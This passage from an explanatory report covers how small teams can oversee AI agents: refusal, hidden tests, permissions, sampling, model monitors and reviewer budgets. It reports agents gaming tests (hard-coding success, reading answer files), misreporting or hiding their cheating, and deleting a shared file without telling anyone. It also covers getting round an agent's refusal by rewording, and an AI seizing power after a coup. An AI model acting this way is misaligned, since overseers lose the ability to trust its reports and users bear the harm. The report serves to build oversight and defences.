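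It also matters how much people actually restrain one another. Suppose a scheme needs 60 people, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 95%, compared with only 14% if the scheme needs three people. If those three use many copies of one agent, and the copies all respond in the same way, the agent adds little more protection than a fourth person would. If the agent also has a 5% chance of refusing or reporting, the total rises to about 19%.

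Large staffs have often failed to prevent wrongdoing, so the 60 people may not be as independent as the calculation assumes. The American bank Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees over several years for opening accounts that customers hadn't requested. Many had been under pressure to meet sales targets, and some who complained to the bank's ethics line said they were fired for it. In ACFE's survey, 31% of frauds involved at least three people, and the median loss from these was almost six times that from frauds committed by one person. These examples show that people can't be relied on to refuse, but they don't show that refusal is rare, because schemes that collapse when somebody refuses seldom become scandals or fraud cases.

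Employees who never refuse an instruction can still report fraud. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds in the survey, and 55% of the tips came from employees, so employee tips exposed about 24% of all the frauds. A company that replaces its staff with agents loses most of that source. It still has its customers and suppliers, who exposed another 14%. Outsiders also uncovered Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which a full staff of engineers and managers had not stopped. Researchers drove the cars on ordinary roads and measured far more pollution than the official tests had shown. But if suppliers and customers also delegate their accounts to agents, fewer people outside the company will notice a strange invoice.

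### Building refusal into agents

Perhaps agents could refuse improper instructions themselves. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers set and enforce rules against misuse, and audit their systems for secret loyalties. An agent has some advantages over an employee, since it has no salary to lose or family to support. Training a widely used model to refuse fraud affects every company that uses it. An agent can also record each instruction, which few employees do.

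An agent's refusal is easier to get around, though. An employee who refuses to falsify an invoice remembers being asked and may tell someone, whereas an agent that starts afresh each time has no memory of the request unless somebody keeps the log. If an agent refuses 95% of the time and a founder asks 20 times, changing the wording enough to make the attempts independent, there is a 64% chance that it complies at least once. The founder could also switch to a model that refuses less often, or divide the fraud into steps that each look innocent.

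Training agents to refuse therefore shifts the restraint from the many people who would have done the work to the few who train and configure the agents. If those few are planning the wrongdoing, they can remove the refusal as easily as the finance employee could edit the approval agent. This is why Davidson and colleagues also want several parties to have access to the most capable systems, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent provider.

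Anyone who uses AI to seize power also risks losing that power to the AI. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one participant points out that such a person would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. The participant concludes that an attempted coup would make it much easier for AI systems with their own goals to take power. That risk might deter a cautious plotter, but it would make a reckless one more dangerous to everyone else.

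A small company can't rely on its agents' records if the founders can edit them. An outside accountant could keep a copy of the payment log and of every change to the agents' instructions, stored where the founders can't alter it. The accountant wouldn't have to read it every week. If a co-founder, an investor or a restaurant later suspected wrongdoing, they could find out who had added a supplier or told the support agent to defend the charges.

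## Replacing human review with tests, limits and machine checks

Some software teams no longer ask people to read the code their agents write. They spend that time on tests, limits on what agents can do, and machine checks of the agents' work. Two such teams, one at OpenAI and one at the security company StrongDM, described their methods in February 2026.

### Two teams that stopped reading code

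In late August 2025, three OpenAI engineers started a new product and decided not to write any code by hand. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote everything, including tests and documentation. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that after five months the product had about a million lines of code and hundreds of users inside the company. The team had grown to seven and merged roughly 1,500 changes. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

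People on the team may review a change but don't have to. ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* describes the rule more strictly, as no human code review, and identifies the product as an agent that analyses data. Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until those agents have no more objections. It can also start a private copy of the application, click through the interface and read the logs, so it can reproduce a reported bug and test whether a fix works. The engineers turned many of their preferences into automatically enforced rules, including one that limits which parts of the program may depend on which others. If an agent breaks that rule, the error message includes instructions for fixing the code.

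Agents copied whatever patterns they found in the code, including bad ones, so at first the team spent every Friday cleaning up. It later wrote its principles into the codebase and had agents search regularly for violations. Lopopolo says a person can review most of the resulting corrections in under a minute, so people evidently still look at some of the code.

A three-person team at StrongDM, which sells software that controls access to companies' databases and servers, went further and forbade people to write or review code (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). The team, founded in July 2025, also suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI usage.

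The agents soon found shortcuts, such as writing "return true", which makes a program report success whatever happens. The team therefore moved from ordinary tests to what it calls scenarios, which describe something a user wants to do from start to finish. It often keeps these outside the codebase so that an agent can't rewrite them to match its code. An AI model judges the results, and the team measures what share of the attempts would probably satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team had agents build working imitations of six services its software connects to, including Slack and Google Drive. According to StrongDM's *Factory*, people specify what they want and correct the system as a whole.

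Both teams produced working software. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) recalls visiting StrongDM's team three months after it started and seeing the imitated services and a swarm of simulated testers running. The team has since published a storage system of about 32,000 lines. McCarthy's and Lopopolo's accounts show that a few people can build a product this way, but neither reports how many errors reached users, so it is unclear how reliable the software is.

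Willison admires the hidden scenarios, which resemble an outside testing team, but says security software is the last thing he would expect people to build with unreviewed code. Cost is another objection, since at $20,000 a month per engineer, a company with three founders would spend $60,000 a month. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that dropping review inverts how people assign responsibility for software, and that regulation isn't prepared for this. A commentary on OpenAI's experiment, published on the programmer Martin Fowler's website and also titled *Harness Engineering*, recommends directing human input to where it matters most instead of trying to eliminate it.

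The access-management company Delinea completed its purchase of StrongDM in March 2026 (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*). Delinea said it bought StrongDM to combine the two companies' access controls, so the sale is not much evidence for or against the StrongDM team's way of writing software. At OpenAI, Lopopolo didn't yet know whether a codebase written entirely by agents would stay coherent over several years, and warned other teams not to expect the same results without a similar investment.

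### The argument for reading less

The case for dropping most human review has four premises:

1. A team can't read everything its agents produce.
2. It can check the results without reading the work.
3. Those checks don't fail together with the agent.
4. The team can cheaply undo whatever slips through.

Therefore the team loses little by reading less, and should spend its time on better checks.

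The strongest point for the argument is that a test checks every piece of work, while a person checks only the pieces they read. Suppose that two of the 20 errors the booking company's agents make each week are leaks of diners' names. By checking 120 of 400 pieces and catching 80% of the errors in them, the founders catch an average of about 0.5 leaks a week. An automatic test that runs on all 400 pieces and catches 90% of leaks would catch 1.8. If the test takes two hours to write, the founders miss eight checks, one time only, which would have caught about 0.3 errors of any kind.

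TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports that security specialists don't always recommend human approval for companies about to run thousands of agents.

Whether the argument works depends on what the team is building. Suppose the booking company's agents build both a dashboard that shows the founders how many tables each restaurant filled and a payroll system that restaurants use to pay 1,000 employees every month.

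The claim that nobody can read everything is roughly true of the OpenAI team. If an engineer reads 400 lines an hour, a million lines take 2,500 hours. Three engineers working 40 hours a week for 22 weeks have 2,640 hours, so they could have read the code but done almost nothing else. But a team can still choose what to read. If 2,000 lines of the payroll system turn hours into pay, a founder can read them in five hours. The dashboard's code may be just as short, but a mistake in it would harm few people.

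**Checking results.** Software is unusually easy to check. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, calls it something of an exception because a program can verify the output and errors surface quickly. In law, by contrast, a qualified person has to judge the work.

Payroll is surprisingly well suited to automated tests. Contracts and tax rules determine what each employee should receive, and a restaurant has years of old payslips to compare with the new system's results. The dashboard has nothing similar to check against, and if the founders never decided whether a cancelled booking counts as a filled table, no test can establish whether the chart is right. Mechanical Orchard, which also sells development without human review, sets two conditions for it in *The Software Dark Factory*: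 knowing what you want and knowing how to prove that you got it. Payroll can meet both for ordinary employees, but this is harder for a waiter who changes jobs mid-month while on sick leave, because the old payslips may not include such a case.

**Shared failures.** A check is little use if it fails whenever the agent does. If an agent misreads an overtime rule and then writes both the calculation and its test, the test will pass despite the error. An agent may also try to pass the test without doing the work properly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of them cheated in the first round.

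People who use the product can provide an independent check. A founder who looks at the dashboard every morning will probably notice if a busy restaurant shows no bookings. Employees also check their own pay, but while they are likely to complain if they receive $50 too little, they may not notice or report receiving $50 too much.

**Undoing mistakes.** OpenAI's team lets agents merge changes with few obstacles because, in Lopopolo's words, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". That approach suits the dashboard because a founder can restore yesterday's version in minutes. But if the dashboard wrongly showed a restaurant losing customers and the founder dropped it, restoring the earlier version won't reverse that decision.

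Payroll errors are harder to undo because the money has already been paid out. If the system pays 1,000 people the wrong amount and each correction takes 15 minutes, fixing the errors takes 250 hours. Some employees may miss their rent in the meantime. If the system sends salary information to the wrong people, the company cannot undo the disclosure.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the Reward Hacking in the Wild project, gives a rough idea of how often damage is recoverable. The project collected 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving and had a language model rate the harm. It rated 40.7% as causing no real damage, 38.1% as a recoverable loss, 17.1% as costly to recover from and 3.4% as irreversible or critical. By these ratings, about four in five cases were harmless or recoverable, though the reports are unverified and people may be more likely to post about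 a disaster than a nuisance. If the same proportions applied to a team that had 20 incidents, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one was irreversible or critical.

The argument therefore works for the dashboard, except that its terms still need to be defined, but fails for payroll, mainly because mistakes there are harder to undo. A team could make many payroll errors as easy to correct as dashboard errors by holding each month's payments for a day before releasing them.

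### Tests the agent can't see or change

Hidden tests make it harder for an agent to pass by cheating. If a visible test checks that 40 hours at $20 an hour produces $800 in pay, an agent could pass it by writing a program that always returns $800. But if the founders also test the program against 50 old payslips that the agent can't access, it will fail on almost all of them. The agent can pass reliably only by calculating pay correctly, at least for the kinds of employee in the sample.

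Telling agents not to cheat is a weaker substitute for human review. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and examined all 1,518 runs. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and warnings made four models cheat more.

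Hiding the answers takes some care, because in those runs agents searched the internet for published solutions and read answer files on the machines that ran the test. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information it wasn't meant to have. The same can happen if a founder stores the payslips in a folder that the agent can open.

Hidden tests also become less reliable each time the founders tell the agent which payslip it got wrong, because it can adjust the program to that case. To limit this, the founders can report just the general problem, such as "overtime is too low", and keep a last batch of payslips to use once, before release.

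These tests miss problems that nobody thought to include and differences between the test and the real world. For example, StrongDM's imitation of Slack may accept a message that the real Slack rejects. The team's developers tried to reduce that risk by requiring their imitations to work with the services' own widely used software libraries. Somebody also has to write the scenarios, which state what the product should do. If a founder delegates this to the same agent that builds the product, the tests are no longer an independent check on its work.

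### Permissions and reversible actions

Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage it can do, even if nobody notices an error. An agent with read-only access to the bookings can produce a wrong chart, but it can't delete a booking even if it misunderstands the task, cheats or follows a malicious instruction. PocketOS lost its data because its agent could use a key that allowed far more than anyone intended.

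Teams can now buy tools that set fairly narrow permissions for agents. Smith (2026) reports in *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* that GitHub, a code-hosting service, lets administrators separate the right to change code from the right to start automated workflows. An agent could then propose a change to payroll code without being able to start the workflow that releases it. In *Delinea launches runtime authorisation for AI agents*, Lagonsin (2026) describes a Delinea product that checks each command while an agent works and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person.

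Dang's *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show* offers some evidence that such limits work. When researchers told five models to cheat, one fixed rule on tool use reduced successful cheating by roughly 79%, though about a fifth of it remained. Dang works for a security company with an interest in the result.

This protection doesn't prevent harm that an agent can do with the permissions it needs. A payroll agent has to be able to prepare payments, so it can prepare wrong ones. The founders might add a rule that blocks payroll if the month's total differs from the previous month's by more than 2%. If 1,000 employees earn $3,000 a month each, the total is $3 million and the rule allows a difference of $60,000. It would stop an agent that moved a decimal point in everyone's pay, but not one that overpaid everyone by $50, which adds up to $50,000. A second rule limiting the change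 in each person's pay would catch some of these cases, but it would also block legitimate bonuses, which a founder would then have to approve.

Reversibility helps with errors that permissions let through. It needs a saved earlier state, enough time to notice the error and somebody with the authority to restore that state. A one-day hold on payments gives the restaurant time to check a list of unusual changes, but if nobody checks it, the hold only delays the mistake. Backups also have limits. A company that restores last night's copy loses everything its customers have entered since, and a company that has never practised restoring a backup may find that it doesn't work. Reid and colleagues recommend that reviewers be able to stop an agent, take away its tools and reverse actions that haven't yet taken effect, since otherwise they can approve but not really intervene.

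### Reading only the riskiest work

Sorting work by risk lets a team spend its review time where errors would do the most harm. Reid and colleagues suggest letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and having people review those that are irreversible, unfamiliar, visible outside the company or likely to have a large effect, as well as any the system is unsure about.

Suppose 80 of the booking company's 400 weekly pieces of work are high-risk, and 5% of the high-risk pieces and 5% of the rest contain errors. That makes four high-risk pieces with errors and 16 others. The founders have time for 120 checks, and each check has an 80% chance of catching an error if there is one.

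| Errors that escape per week | 120 pieces chosen at random | All 80 high-risk pieces, 40 others |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Other | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| Total | 15.2 | 15.2 |

The founders let through the same total number of errors, because they make the same number of checks and errors are equally common in both groups. But they let through about a quarter as many of the errors that could do serious harm.

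This depends on sorting the work correctly. An agent asked to change how the dashboard displays dates might edit a shared function that payroll uses to decide which month a shift belongs to. The agent would summarize this as a small change to a chart. A rule based on the files and data affected would send the change to a founder, but a rule based on the agent's description wouldn't. Somebody also has to read some of the work classed as low-risk from time to time, because the founders can't otherwise find out that the sorting is wrong.

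### How large a random sample has to be

If a share *p* of the work contains errors, the chance that a random sample of *n* pieces includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, *n* has to be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). At an error rate of 1%, this is 299 pieces. The simpler approximation 3/*p* gives 300. The sample has to be larger if the reader overlooks some errors, as the last column shows.

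| Error rate | Pieces to read for a 95% chance of including an error | Pieces to read for a 95% chance of catching one, at a detection rate of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 5% | 59 | 74 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 |

At 15 minutes each, 373 checks take about 93 hours, or a little over three weeks of the founders' checking time. These figures assume the sample is a small fraction of the total work. If a single week's work is 400 pieces and four are wrong, reading 211 gives a 95% chance of including an error.

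Reviewing a small sample catches few of the errors. If the agents produce 10,000 pieces of work with 100 errors, a sample of 299 will contain about three of them, and the other 97 or so will take effect. Sampling is mainly useful for estimating the error rate and learning what kinds of errors the other checks miss. A founder who finds that an agent has put overtime in the wrong month can write a test that checks every payslip for that error.

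Sampling finds common errors but usually misses rare ones. If the payroll system underpays everyone who works at night, a sample of 30 payslips will probably reveal it. If it miscalculates one person's pay in 10,000, the founders would have to read about 30,000 payslips for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. For errors that are rare and very harmful, they need to limit what the agent can do.

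### Monitoring by other models

A second AI model can read everything an agent does, including the work that human reviewers don't sample. It can flag signs of trouble, such as an agent changing a test after failing it, using a password the task doesn't require or reporting an action that doesn't appear in its log. But models tend to make the same errors, which limits how much the second one adds.

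The monitor should look at what the agent did, because the agent's own account is unreliable. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most didn't admit it when asked.

Reid and colleagues warn that a model used as a judge may also be too agreeable towards the system it evaluates. If developers train an agent on a judge's scores, the agent may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. They therefore advise keeping the scores of safety monitors out of training.

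Catching a cheat may not stop other agents that see it from cheating too. In Vaid's experiments, agents worked with a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record showed an accepted cheat, 94% of agents also cheated. When it showed a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected, 34% still cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on later work. Given a new problem and an empty record, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose earlier record had been empty.

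A codebase is also a shared record. OpenAI's team noticed that Codex copied bad patterns already in the code, a milder form of the same problem. If a team's monitor finds a cheat, the team should therefore reject the change and remove the cheat from anywhere other agents will read it.

### How often agents cheat

How much a team needs these checks depends partly on which agent it uses. In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, published results that show how much agents differ. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which the agent cheats. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up space in a shared file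 store deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

The last column applies the sampling formula to some of the results, assuming that the reader recognises every cheat.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Runs to read for a 95% chance of seeing a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 373 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 72 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 36 |
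| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 15 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 4 |

If the founders' own work gave agents as many opportunities to cheat as these scenarios, Astra would cheat in about three of 400 pieces a week and Gemini 3.8 Flash in about 251. If the founders read 120 of Flash's pieces and caught every cheat in them, about 176 would remain. Three people could not read enough to make up for the difference between the models, so choosing another model is by far the easier precaution.

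A founder who reads a few dozen of Astra's runs will probably find nothing, which is consistent with a rate of 0.8% but also fairly consistent with a rate several times as high. A team that picks a model with a low score can reasonably read less of the model's low-risk work, but it will need other evidence, such as results from hidden tests and planted failures, that the score applies to its own tasks.

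Small differences between models shouldn't influence the choice much. Faisal reports that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which would mean five to 31 cheats in 400 pieces. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

A model's score may not carry over to other settings either. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that an earlier Astra model took unauthorised actions in simulated security tests more often than two older OpenAI models. The institute ran those tests with some of the model's safeguards turned off, and the tests differ greatly from everyday office work, so the results don't contradict Gray Swan's figures. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also reports cheating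 in each of its capability evaluations.

The score also doesn't count honest mistakes. An agent that never cheats can still misread the overtime rule. At Anthropic, engineers reverted agents' code no more often than people's, but that is weak evidence about errors nobody has noticed.

For the two products, the results are more useful as a warning than as reassurance. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that cheating on minor tasks suggests worse trouble where more is at stake. An agent that invents figures for the dashboard should not be given payroll work. But six months of honest work on the dashboard is not enough to show that an agent can be trusted with payroll, which is a harder test of honesty.

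### A budget for reviewers' attention

All these arrangements still leave some human review, and a team can overload its reviewers. Reid and colleagues propose giving each reviewer a capacity budget, the most review they can sustain over a given period, set separately for each level of risk. They point out that a team can exceed this limit long before anything visibly fails.

The system would track how long requests wait, how many a reviewer approves per hour, how long they spend on each one, and how often they refer a case to someone else or overrule an agent. It would also plant known failures among the real requests and count how many the reviewers catch, as airports do with fake weapons. For failures taken from past work, Reid and colleagues suggest having people examine the cases with plenty of time, then comparing what they find with what reviewers catch at their normal pace. The difference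 shows how many errors reviewers miss because of the workload.

If the load exceeds the budget, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which agents produce as much as they can and people read faster to keep up. Reid and colleagues don't suggest a number for the maximum, which would depend on the work, and they don't report a trial of the proposal.

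At the booking company, planting ten failures a week would take five of the founders' 30 checking hours if each takes 15 minutes to prepare and 15 to check. That would leave time for 100 checks of real work instead of 120, so the founders would catch 4.0 of the week's 20 errors instead of 4.8.

By planting failures, the founders learn how good their checks are. If they catch 40% of the planted failures instead of the 80% they assumed, they are probably catching only half as many real errors as they thought, and may decide to check fewer pieces of work more carefully. A founder can't be tested on a failure they prepared, so the founders would have to take turns.

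The limit on output could be a much greater burden than the planting. If the founders required a person to read everything, their agents could produce only 100 pieces a week instead of 400. If they required it only for the 80 high-risk pieces, the agents could carry on as before, and the founders could use the other 20 checks for a random sample of low-risk work. But high-risk work could then grow by only a quarter before it used up all 100 checks. If the agents doubled their output, they would produce 160 high-risk pieces a week, and 60 would have to wait. The founders could then let the dashboard agents run and pause some of the work on payroll.

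A small team also has no spare reviewers. If one founder is ill, the other two have 20 hours for review between them that week. Planted failures take five of those hours, which leaves time for 60 real checks, so 20 of the week's 80 high-risk pieces have to wait. They could check all 80 by suspending the planted failures that week.

The founders will be most inclined to raise the limit when it matters most, such as the week before they deliver the payroll system to a large restaurant chain. Nobody inside the company can stop them, because they set the limit and gain from exceeding it. They could promise the chain in writing to hold back high-risk changes when the limit is reached, and send the chain the weekly figures. That would make it harder to change the limit quietly, though the chain would still have to trust the figures.
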